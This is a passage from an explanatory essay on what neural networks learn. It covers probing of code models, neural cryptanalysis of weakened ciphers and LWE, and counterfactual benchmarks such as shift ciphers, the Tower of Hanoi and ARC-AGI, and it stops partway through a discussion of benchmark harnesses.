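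Jin and Rinard also looked for signs that the model represents operations it has not yet written. Their strongest probe scored 77.3% on the robot's state two operations ahead, while assuming that the state won't change scores 75.6%. For one operation ahead, that assumption scores 83.9% and the probe 79.2%. The assumption has an advantage because it starts from the robot's true current state, which the probe has to estimate, but the results are still weak evidence of planning. Jin and Rinard make a reasonable case that the model represents something about what its programs do, but their claim to have refuted the opposite view seems too strong.

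### What a probe can and can't show

The main weakness of a probe is that it detects information without showing that the network uses it. You can tell the time from a flagpole's shadow, but the flagpole doesn't use the time for anything. The Othello experiment addressed this by changing the network's internal board and checking whether its predictions changed. Jin and Rinard's intervention instead changed what the probe had to predict and left the model's activity alone, so it tested what the activity contains, not what it causes.

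Negative results are also hard to interpret. The first simple Othello probes failed because they tested for black and white pieces, while the network recorded pieces as "mine" and "yours". *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, notes that probes are mainly useful to researchers who already have some idea of which properties matter, and that it is difficult to make absolute claims about the quality of a network's representations.

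These problems also arise in large models. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applied probes to two models as they edited real software and found that every probe could predict its property of the current program well above chance. But in one of the two sets of tasks, over 92% of the programs could be compiled, so a probe that always predicted successful compilation would be right most of the time, and raw accuracy would be misleading. A model could also contain this information without using it to choose its next edit.

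Whether these networks understand anything depends on what "understand" means. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the modular addition network as moving from rote memorisation to "principled understanding", because the network learned the principle behind the separate facts. That description is fair if understanding means having a general method and using it, but probing a network can't settle Searle's question of whether manipulating symbols by rules is enough for understanding.

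### Training on what programs do

If a model has trouble working out what happens inside a program, developers can put that information in its training data. *CWM* (2025) introduced Meta's Code World Model, which applies the idea behind the Neural Programmer-Interpreter to ordinary Python, though at 32 billion weights it isn't small. Part of its training data came from recording what programs did as they ran, and part came from agents working in software environments.

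*Debugging code world models* (2026) explains the trace format. Suppose a function sets y to x + 1 and returns y, and a program calls it with 3. The trace records the call and the state "x is 3", then the line that was run and the state "x is unchanged, y is 4", then the return of 4. The model learns to predict each line and the state after it. Its training data includes these states, which Jin and Rinard's model had to infer.

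*CWM* reports that its model can simulate Python step by step, but calls its findings on how this helps with writing code early. An ordinary interpreter runs a program faster and without mistakes, so the simulation is useful mainly if it helps the model predict what code will do while still writing it.

A model trained on Python may not be able to follow the rules of an unfamiliar language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests this by giving models unchanged programs along with written rules that change what the symbols mean. The test closely resembles Jin and Rinard's swap, except that the model itself has to apply the new meanings.

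*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) used the same approach with open-source coding models. The models had to predict whether a program would run successfully and, if it wouldn't, which rule it broke. They did best on short programs written by people, under the standard rules. Accuracy was lower on long, complicated programs, and it dropped sharply when the researchers swapped or disguised the familiar keywords, apparently because the models kept applying the meanings they had learned in training. This is close to the weakness that Yellin predicted for new programming frameworks, although these models had only the written rules, while an agent could run the program and read the error message.

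## Networks trained to attack ciphers from examples

In the 1990s, Tim May predicted in the *Cyphernomicon*, a guide written for the cypherpunk mailing list, that neural networks would be of limited use against modern ciphers. He gave two reasons. A method that gradually improves its guesses needs some sign that it is getting closer, but a key is either right or useless. Networks also need structure in their data, and the output of a good cipher looks random. May thought networks might still help with "peripheral aspects", such as guessing badly chosen passwords.

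The modern ciphers he named included RSA and DES. His prediction would be wrong if a network trained on examples broke such a cipher at full strength. Experiments on older or weakened ciphers can't refute it, but they show whether networks find the structure that remains in those ciphers, and whether they find it better than cryptanalysts do.

### A network that learned to decrypt Enigma messages

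In *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Greydanus (2018) trained an LSTM on three historical ciphers. Zaremba and Sutskever had used the same design on Python programs. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword. The keyword KEY gives shifts of 10, 4 and 24 places, so HELLO becomes RIJVS. The Autokey cipher uses the keyword once and then takes its shifts from the message itself, so HELLO becomes RIJSS. The Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, passed each letter through three wheels that turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing.

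In each example, the network received a key and an encrypted message, and learned to output the original. The messages were random letters, so the network couldn't use patterns in English spelling. The Enigma network had a memory of 3,000 units and over 30 million weights. It passed 99% accuracy after about 500,000 training steps, although Greydanus's blog post on the project gives 96–97%.

This is imitation of a machine rather than codebreaking. Anyone with an Enigma and the key can already read the message, but an attacker doesn't have the key. Greydanus says he wasn't trying to crack the Enigma, and that the original codebreakers needed fewer calculations than his network uses in a single pass.

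A closer comparison is with Marian Rejewski, the Polish cryptographer who in the 1930s worked out how the Enigma machine was built by comparing messages, keys and their encryptions. Greydanus acknowledges that Rejewski needed far less data than the network. The network's task was also narrower, because Greydanus fixed the choice of wheels and their ring settings and left out the plugboard. Only the three starting positions varied, which left 26³ = 17,576 settings out of more than 10²³.

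The network saw each of those settings hundreds of times, so it might have memorised them separately. To check, Greydanus kept one key, the letters KEY, out of training, and the network decrypted 20 messages that used it. A single key is a small test, but a network that had stored a separate table for each training key would have failed it.

He also trained networks on a task closer to an attack, which was to work out the keyword from a message and its encrypted version. Accuracy was over 99% for Vigenère and over 95% for Autokey. With both texts available, though, a person can find a Vigenère keyword by subtraction. H became R, which is ten letters later, so the first letter of the key is K, ten letters after A. Greydanus left the same test on the Enigma for future work. None of these results contradicts May's argument, because the old ciphers are full of structure.

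### How a network learned to recognise Speck

Aron Gohr's 2019 attack on Speck32/64 is a better test because Speck is a modern design. It relies on differential cryptanalysis, a conventional technique in which the attacker encrypts two messages with a chosen difference between them and studies how the resulting ciphertexts differ.

Addition makes the difference hard to follow. The numbers 12 and 13 differ in one digit. Adding 5 to both gives 17 and 18, which still differ in one digit, but adding 7 gives 19 and 20, which differ in two, because only the second sum carries. An attacker who doesn't know what the cipher is adding can only estimate how likely each new difference is.

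*A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, by Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, describes Gohr's method in detail. He used pairs of messages that differed in one particular bit. Speck's first round moves this bit to the top of a 16-bit number, where any carry is discarded, so the difference after one round is always the same. In the second round, the addition has eight possible outcomes. The most likely has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. The possibilities multiply with each further round, until every difference is about equally likely and there is no pattern left to detect.

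Gohr trained his network on 10 million pairs of encrypted messages. In about half of them, the original messages differed in the chosen bit, and in the rest, the second message was random. Each pair was labeled only as real or random. The network had about 100,000 weights and gave each pair a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as real. Gohr compared it with a conventional distinguisher, which used a precomputed table to look up how likely each difference was.

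| Rounds | Conventional table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

At eight rounds, the network's classification of a single pair is barely more reliable than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Combining many classifications is still useful, because the network labelled 51.9% of real pairs as real, but only 49.2% of random ones. It would therefore label about 5,190 pairs as real in a batch of 10,000 real pairs, and about 4,920 in a batch of 10,000 random ones. Chance rarely shifts such a count by more than 100.

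The attack finds the key by scoring guesses at the last round's key, as described earlier. Gohr measured beforehand how the scores respond to keys that are wrong in particular ways, so the attack can use the scores from one guess to choose the next. With enough rounds removed from the cipher, then, wrong guesses can help locate the right key, unlike in May's picture of a needle on a flat plain.

Conventional differential analysis covers the opening rounds, and combining it with the network recovers keys for 11 rounds. Benamira and colleagues report an estimate of 2³⁸ steps for this attack, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier one, which is about 256 times less work. The attack uses around 23,000 pairs of messages.

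Later neural attacks reached 13 of Speck's 22 rounds, with the help of more conventional analysis. A conventional attack from 2016 already covered 14 rounds, but it needed about 2⁶²·⁵ steps, roughly a third of the work of trying every key. Neural networks have reduced the computation needed to attack weakened versions of the cipher, but they have not broken more rounds than conventional methods.

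### What the network had found

The result surprised cryptographers because a fairly small network had beaten a carefully calculated table. Benamira and colleagues set out to discover how.

The table uses only the difference between two encrypted messages, while the network receives both messages. When Benamira and colleagues trained new networks on the difference alone, accuracy fell to 90.6% at five rounds and 75.4% at six, about the same as the table. Gohr had already shown that the five-round network used something besides the difference. He altered both messages of a real pair in the same random way, which leaves their difference unchanged, and the network could still distinguish altered pairs from unaltered ones 70.7% of the time.

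Part of the answer is that an encrypted message reveals half of Speck's state before the last round. That round makes the new right half by rotating the old right half and combining it with the new left half by XOR, which anyone can reverse without the key.

Benamira and colleagues took the five-round pairs that the network had scored highly and used saved keys to decrypt them by one and two rounds. The differences at these earlier rounds showed strong regularities. In about 88% of real pairs, the difference after the third round has a particular pattern of bits, and the network classified 99.3% of the pairs with that pattern as real. These pairs make up nearly all of the real pairs that it recognised.

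They then built a distinguisher without a neural network. For each pair, it tries all 4,096 values of the relevant bits of the last round's key, undoes the round with each value and averages the probabilities of the resulting differences. Its accuracy was 93.0% at five rounds, 78.8% at six and 60.3% at seven, which matched the network at five and six rounds and came close at seven. The two distinguishers classified 97.6% of the five-round pairs the same way.

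The network made better use of a familiar weakness than the specialists had, and they caught up after studying it. This is still hard to reconcile with the claim that networks only imitate their examples, because each example was a pair of encrypted messages with a label and contained no cryptanalysis to imitate.

The explanation is less complete for more rounds. At six rounds, the pattern appears in only about half of the real pairs, but the network recognises 72% of them. Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) write that it is still unclear which features such networks exploit. However, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers*, provide some evidence that the features are simple. They restricted the weights of Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1 and replaced its multiplications with logical operations. This cut the number of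 operations to 13.9% of the original and lowered accuracy by only 2.87%. Four logical operations could replace the first layer's 128 filters with almost no loss of accuracy.

### More ciphers and a few more rounds

Researchers have applied the method to other ciphers, with similar results. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text* (2021) describes tests on TEA, another cipher built from additions, rotations and XOR. At seven rounds, a network needed 256 samples to recognise the cipher's output reliably, while a conventional distinguisher needed about a million. But limited memory kept the researchers from running the network on more than eight rounds, and a conventional method worked on more rounds than that. The network also worked only for the key it had trained on.

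Another limitation is that a person has to choose the difference between the messages, and the best choice isn't obvious. Benamira and colleagues tried a difference whose most likely five-round path is 16 times as probable as the best path from Gohr's, and the network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 75.9%. They suggest choosing a difference that stays predictable until one or two rounds before the end. Emanuele Bellini, one of the TEA researchers, has said it would be very interesting if machine learning could find such patterns by itself.

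The 2025 paper *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* extended neural distinguishers to 14 rounds of Simon and 17 of Simeck, out of 32 in each full cipher. The attacker also gets unusually favourable conditions, including messages encrypted under two keys with a known relationship. Accuracy on Simeck falls from 100% at 12 rounds to 60.4% at 15, 51.3% at 16 and 50.4% at 17. The key-recovery attack on 17 rounds succeeds 40% of the time and takes about 2⁵⁴ steps. According to the paper, its key-recovery attacks look weak beside earlier neural ones because some of the usual conventional techniques don't work in this setting.

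Nobody can yet predict how many rounds will bring the accuracy down to 50%. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, note that the evidence for these methods is largely experimental, with no theory to explain their performance. But in each case, every extra round removes some of the remaining structure, and designers can add rounds with little extra computation.

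### Learning with errors

Public-key systems such as RSA don't consist of rounds, so researchers weaken them in other ways. Neural attacks have mainly targeted learning with errors (LWE), a noisy problem related to parity that underlies several new encryption standards. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) describes it as recovering a secret list of numbers from noisy sums.

In a toy version, the secret is the list 1, 0, 0, 1. Each sample starts with four random public numbers. The secret's owner multiplies each one by the matching secret number, adds up the products, takes the remainder after division by 23 and adds a small error.

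| Public numbers | Sum | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 12, 20, 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 | +1 | 15 |
| 18, 3, 7, 11 | 18 + 11 = 29, remainder 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 2, 21, 9, 16 | 2 + 16 = 18 | 0 | 18 |

The attacker sees the first and last columns. A guess is easy to check because the right secret gives values within 1 of every result, while the guess 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 17, 21 and 0, most of which are far off. Finding the secret is harder because the errors make Gaussian elimination fail, as they do with parity.

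This example has only 16 possible secrets made of zeros and ones, but realistic versions have hundreds of numbers in the list. The length of the list is called the dimension, n, and the divisor is called the modulus, q. A small n, a large q and a secret that is mostly zeros each make the problem easier for an attacker. Designers of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, have considered these sparse secrets because they make the calculations faster.

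### The SALSA attacks

Researchers at Meta and several universities have attacked LWE with transformers since 2022, when they introduced an attack called SALSA. They train a transformer to predict the published result from the public numbers, using samples that share one secret. If it predicts better than chance, it must have learned something about the secret.

The attack then extracts the secret by changing one public number at a time. In the first row of the toy example, replacing the 12 does not change the sum, because the secret has a 0 in that position, but adding 11 to the 5 changes it by 11. If the network's predictions respond the same way on average, they reveal which positions in the secret are nonzero.

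The predictions don't need to be accurate. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023) report in *SALSA VERDE* that secrets become recoverable as soon as the network starts to learn. As with Speck, the attacker can use a slightly informative network to find an exact answer, then check it against the original samples.

The first SALSA attack was only a demonstration. It handled dimensions up to 128, with three or four ones in the secret. There are about 340,000 ways to place three ones in 128 positions, so a computer could try them all. The attack also needed millions of samples.

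The next version, PICANTE, added a conventional step called lattice reduction. Adding or subtracting samples gives new samples with the same secret. In the toy example, subtracting the third row from the first gives 3, −9, 11, −7 with the result −3. The numbers picked out by the secret, 3 and −7, add up to −4, so the error is 1. Lattice reduction searches for combinations in which the public numbers are small, but the errors grow larger. PICANTE could produce millions of training samples this way from only 4n original ones, or 1,400 for n = 350.

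Small numbers help because their sum rarely passes q and wraps round. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) explains that if most sums stay within range, the problem is close enough to ordinary linear regression (fitting a straight line to noisy data) that the attack usually works. This agrees with Takhanov's calculation that narrower inputs leave more information in the gradient. Lattice reduction, done before training, gives the network some slopes to follow on the plain May describes.

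Lattice reduction takes most of the computing. For n = 512, the attack in *SALSA VERDE* needed 840 hours of lattice reduction on about 3,900 processors, or around 3.3 million processor-hours. Training the network then took 17.5 hours on a single graphics chip.

### Networks against other attacks on LWE

Li, Wenger and colleagues found that their attack took less time than a standard lattice attack, although it used more computers in parallel. *TAPAS* cites a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024), as showing that AI attacks match or beat conventional ones when n and q are realistic but the secret is sparse. The benchmark's attacks recovered much denser secrets when the samples came from a bad random number generator, so a flaw in the test data can make an attack look stronger than it is.

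Cool and Cruel (2024), a method that doesn't use a neural network, did nearly as well as the transformers of the time, which raised the question of how much the transformer contributes. Lattice reduction shrinks the later public numbers in each sample but leaves the first ones large. The method tries every possible value for the "cruel" part of the secret, which multiplies the large numbers, and finds the remaining "cool" part by linear regression.

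It also revealed a weakness in the transformers, which succeeded only when the cruel part contained at most three nonzero numbers. In one common setting, the cruel part has 34 positions. There are only about 6,000 ways to place three ones among them, so a simple search could also solve the part of the problem that the transformers were solving.

In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) raised that limit from three to eight by training the network on more samples and repeating them. The table gives the largest number of ones that each attack recovered in secrets made of zeros and ones. In the last three rows, q is about 2⁴¹.

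| Attack | Dimension | Ones recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | up to 128 | 3 or 4 |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 60 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 63 |
| Cool and Cruel (2024) | 512 | 60 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 75 |

Exhaustive search over secrets with 75 ones is infeasible because it would take about 10⁹¹ attempts. VERDE and the 2026 attack also recover secrets that include −1. *Salsa Fresca* reached n = 1,024 with a larger q.

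The 2026 gains need a lot of data. Many of the largest experiments used synthetic samples that imitate the result of lattice reduction. Alfarano and colleagues found that networks recovered secrets at the same rate from synthetic and real samples, but a real attacker would have to reduce real samples. At n = 512, one sample takes about a minute on one processor, so 400 million would take about 760 years on one processor, or four weeks on 10,000. A government could afford that many processors, so the computation required doesn't by itself make such secrets safe.

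The standard systems are safer because their secrets aren't sparse. In one version of Kyber, which the US standards agency NIST selected in 2022, the secret numbers range from −3 to 3, and about 69% of them are nonzero, compared with 15% in the most difficult result above. Kyber's modulus is also much smaller, at just under 2¹². With a modulus of that size and n = 256, the 2026 attack recovered at most 14 ones. *SALSA VERDE* says that it does not attack the NIST standard, and an independent summary in *NoMod* (2025) notes that the original SALSA became less effective as the dimension or the number of nonzero entries grew.

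### Whether training itself sets a limit

In *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (2024), Shafran and colleagues examined whether gradient descent could be a reason for these limits, and proved that it does not make neural attacks weaker in principle. Training usually receives only an average over many samples, while a conventional attack can examine each one separately. But any attack that examines individual samples has a counterpart that works only from averaged gradients.

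Like Abbe and Sandon's theorem, this result removes one general objection, but the network it describes has to imitate an attack that already exists. The result doesn't suggest that ordinary training will find a new attack, or break a secure cipher, which the earlier proofs rule out. *TAPAS* slightly overstates what work of this kind shows when it mentions it as a reason to think that neural attacks could scale further.

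### Ciphers at full strength

May's prediction has held up for the ciphers he had in mind. The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, March 2026) reports that more than two decades of analysis have produced no practical attack on the full number of rounds of AES, the most widely used modern block cipher. None of the networks described here has broken a standard cipher at full strength. They succeed when a cipher has too few rounds or a secret has too many zeros, because these weaknesses leave some statistical structure to find.

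He was too pessimistic about weakened ciphers, where networks have beaten the best published methods and led cryptanalysts to better ones. This is useful because designers use attacks on weakened versions to decide how many rounds a cipher needs. Past results also provide little evidence about attacks that start from a cipher's published design, because these networks saw mainly the cipher's output.

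His guess about peripheral uses turned out to be right. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and an attacker who measures it can sometimes work out the key. Mothukuri and Parizi report that neural networks have extracted AES keys from a single power measurement of a protected device, where a conventional method would need millions. These devices run the full-strength cipher, but the network learns from the hardware's power signals, which have plenty of structure.

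## Tests that alter familiar problems to separate recall from reasoning

The networks that attacked Speck and learning with errors couldn't have recalled their answers, because researchers generated the training examples. But a language model's correct answer may have been in its training text, which is also a concern with coding benchmarks.

Researchers try to separate recall from reasoning by keeping a task's rule and changing something familiar about it, such as the numbers, the alphabet or a convention. Someone who knows how to add can add two numbers they have never seen together. A model that had only stored answers would fail on the altered version, while one that applied the rule would do about as well as before. The comparison is fair only if the altered version is no harder than the original, and many disputes about these tests are over whether it is.

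### One cipher, common and rare keys

With a shift of 13, STAY becomes FGNL. To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places, continuing from Z if you pass A, so N becomes A and F becomes S. With a shift of 2, STAY becomes UVCA, and you decode it the same way with less counting. But a shift of 13 is about 60 times more common in internet text than a shift of 2, because people on online forums often use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers.

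McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this difference to test GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts, told the model which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

| Shift | Sentences decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
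| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | under 3% |

The three shifts that GPT-4 could handle are the three most common ones online. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

Scoring whole sentences could exaggerate the contrast. If a model gets each letter of a 60-letter sentence right 99% of the time, it gets the whole sentence right about 55% of the time. At 94% per letter, that drops to about 2%. But GPT-4's wrong answers on rare shifts were far from correct. McCoy and colleagues counted the single-letter changes needed to correct each answer. The average was 3.4 for a shift of 13 and 68.4 for a shift of 10, where GPT-4 often produced a famous saying unrelated to the message. It had apparently learned a few particular ciphers rather than one procedure that works for any shift.

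Accuracy also depended on the message. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of scrambled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When McCoy and colleagues replaced "own" with "owl" in the first sentence, GPT-4 changed it back.

Probability explains this kind of mistake. Suppose that, in a model's imperfect reading of the cipher, the encoded letters fit "owl" ten times better than "own", but "own" is a thousand times more likely to end the sentence. Overall, "own" is then 100 times more likely. Favoring likely words would help a codebreaker fill gaps in a damaged message, but it causes errors here because the cipher fixes every letter, however odd the message.

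GPT-4 can't have read the scrambled sentences before, so it couldn't have scored even 13% by recalling whole answers. It could still have relied on smaller memorised pieces, such as the encoded forms of common words.

McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on these. Sorting backwards is therefore not much harder in itself, at least for numbers. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that the models can't do them.

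### The same tests on a model trained to reason

A year after the GPT-4 tests, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of them on a newer model, an early version of o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. OpenAI had trained o1 with rewards to work through a chain of thought.

With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, which strict recall can't easily explain. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. o1 also decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether the letters were shifted by 13 places or 12, although a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online.

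Familiarity still mattered when the tasks were harder. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. It did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 on the less likely messages. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the first letter no longer helped, o1 was more accurate at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even where accuracy was the same, o1 sometimes wrote a much longer chain of thought for the rare version.

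McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding a Python interpreter might remove the effect, because its output doesn't depend on what is likely. To decode a shift cipher, a program only has to subtract the shift from each letter's position, going back to Z when it passes A. This works equally well for all 25 shifts and for nonsense messages. An agent with an interpreter would therefore need to write this short program correctly once, instead of having to get every letter right itself.

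### Adding in base 11 and counting from one

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, applied the same idea to "counterfactual tasks", which change a convention that people take for granted. In one, the model has to add numbers in base 11, where the digit A stands for ten and "10" means eleven. To add 59 and 37, you first add 9 and 7, which makes sixteen, or one eleven and five. You write 5 and carry 1. Then 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95, whereas in base 10 it would be 96.

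A wrong answer might only mean that the model didn't know what base 11 was, so Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes after 11A (120). *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises their result as a consistent and substantial drop in performance, even though the models understood the instructions.

In another task, Wu and colleagues told the models to assume that Python counts positions from one instead of zero. Position 1 of the word "code" would then hold "c" rather than "o". McCoy and colleagues report that models reliably did worse under the changed convention. This matters in practice because some languages, including Lua and R, do count from one, and programmers who switch between languages have to keep track of the difference.

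Researchers still use this design. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes the same change to Python's indexing, along with arithmetic in base 8 and base 16. In the 2026 study of program exit codes described earlier, newer open-source models did much worse when researchers swapped familiar keywords, so the weakness isn't limited to the models of 2023.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, made smaller changes by turning school word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. "Mia has 12 apples and buys 3 bags of 5" might become "Omar has 17 pears and buys 4 bags of 6". Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that four of the pears were small.

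The two results need different explanations. Changing the numbers in a problem tests fairly directly whether a model relies on familiarity, although some numbers are harder to calculate with. Adding an irrelevant remark also tests whether the model can ignore a distraction, and it could fail at that without having memorised anything. Both results are for models from 2024 or earlier.

### What a drop in accuracy shows

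People also do worse when the familiar content of a problem changes. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the question is which cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number with a vowel behind it would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by turning over the 4.

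Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. They show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people correctly check the beer and the 16. The logic is the same in both versions, so people's difficulty with the first version shows that familiar content helps them reason, not that they can't reason. Likewise, a drop in a model's score on an altered task shows that the model depends on familiarity, but doesn't by itself show that it has no general method.

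But the comparison doesn't excuse every failure. It would be very strange if a person could decode shifts of 1 and 3 but almost never a shift of 2. A drop that large is good evidence that GPT-4, answering directly, had no general method for shift ciphers. The size of the drop and the remaining score both matter. A model that falls from 95% to 80% still solves most of the altered problems, and someone who thinks it only recalls answers has to explain how it solves them.

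A model can also do worse on an altered problem because the new version requires another skill, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the model relied on recall. One example is a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Models did worse when researchers changed the order of the alphabet, and some researchers concluded that the models could solve only puzzles similar to their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the drop to poor counting rather than an inability to reason by analogy. To find the letter after k in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate k in a list and count along it, and language models were bad at counting. A model that could run code often used it to find exact positions in the list.

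### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of an answer

Another way to alter a problem is to keep its rules and make it bigger, as *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple researchers, did with puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs, largest at the bottom, from one peg to another, using one spare peg. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can never go on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

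The researchers reported that reasoning models solved small versions of the puzzles but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models also wrote much less once the puzzles were too hard for them. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models, with shorter answers. Many readers took the collapse as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

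Critics replied that adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution much longer but no harder to work out. To move a stack, you move everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the rest on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves. Even at five pieces of text per move, a complete answer would take over 160,000 pieces. A model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would finish without a mistake only about 4% of the time.

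*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. In preliminary tests, several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, were asked for a Lua function that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The results show that a model may know the method even if it fails to write out all 32,767 moves. The comment also takes them as a sign of intact reasoning, which goes too far because the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise and models have probably seen the program many times.

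*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out a plainer mistake in River Crossing, where some of the larger versions have no solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* responds that the models had already collapsed on smaller versions. If so, the unsolvable puzzles don't explain that collapse, but they still make the results for larger versions meaningless.

The Apple researchers' best evidence comes from giving the models the algorithm and asking them only to carry it out. The models did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics suggested that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so being given it couldn't help. The researchers then tried Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. The models failed earlier on this puzzle, even though it needs fewer moves.

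That is hard to explain by the length of the answer alone. Part of the reason may be that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, as the comment suggests. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles offer many possible moves, most of them bad. But a model that has the algorithm shouldn't need to search. The results suggest that reasoning models in 2025 were unreliable at following a known procedure for many steps, which a program does easily. They don't show whether the models could work out a procedure.

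### Puzzles with a new rule each time

These tests all start from a familiar problem, whereas Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles each have their own rule. For instance, a puzzle's example grids might each contain two red squares in the same row, with a solution that joins them with a blue line. In the test grid, the two squares might be in the same column, so the solver has to realise that the rule is "join the squares", not "draw a horizontal line". The puzzles need almost no knowledge, and Chollet and colleagues describe the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

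Scores on the first version rose, and in 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released a second version that combined rules in more complicated ways. That December, ARC Prize reported that the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on it. A system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which repeatedly revised its answers, reached 54%. The winner of the foundation's contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on the second version and 97.5% on the first, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

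*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes much of the progress in 2025 to refinement, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and tries again. This worked even for very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, scored 45% on the first version of ARC by repeatedly improving its internal answer, a result that memorised internet text can't explain.

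However, a model may also score highly on a fixed set of puzzles because it has practised on thousands of similar ones, though not on the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the benchmark, warns that even carefully made sets can lead to overfitting once developers build training data aimed at the benchmark.

The third version therefore uses games in which the player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model completed 60% of the games. ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it.

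An entry in an early preview of the contest shows why actions are counted. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built a system with no training. It mapped the positions it had reached and explored systematically from there. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and came third, well ahead of the language models of the time. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a player has understood the game, but completing it in few actions is better evidence.

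The table shows how quickly scores rose after the third version came out in March 2026, using results from ARC Prize's Standard set-up.

| Model | When reported | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best models at release | March–April 2026 | below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

In March, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had described its games as the only general test of this kind that AI systems had not yet mastered. Chollet had said that improvement this fast would count as real progress.

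### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for GPT-6 Astra, which was 99.9%. The model and the unpublished games were the same for both scores, but the harness was different. The harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work.

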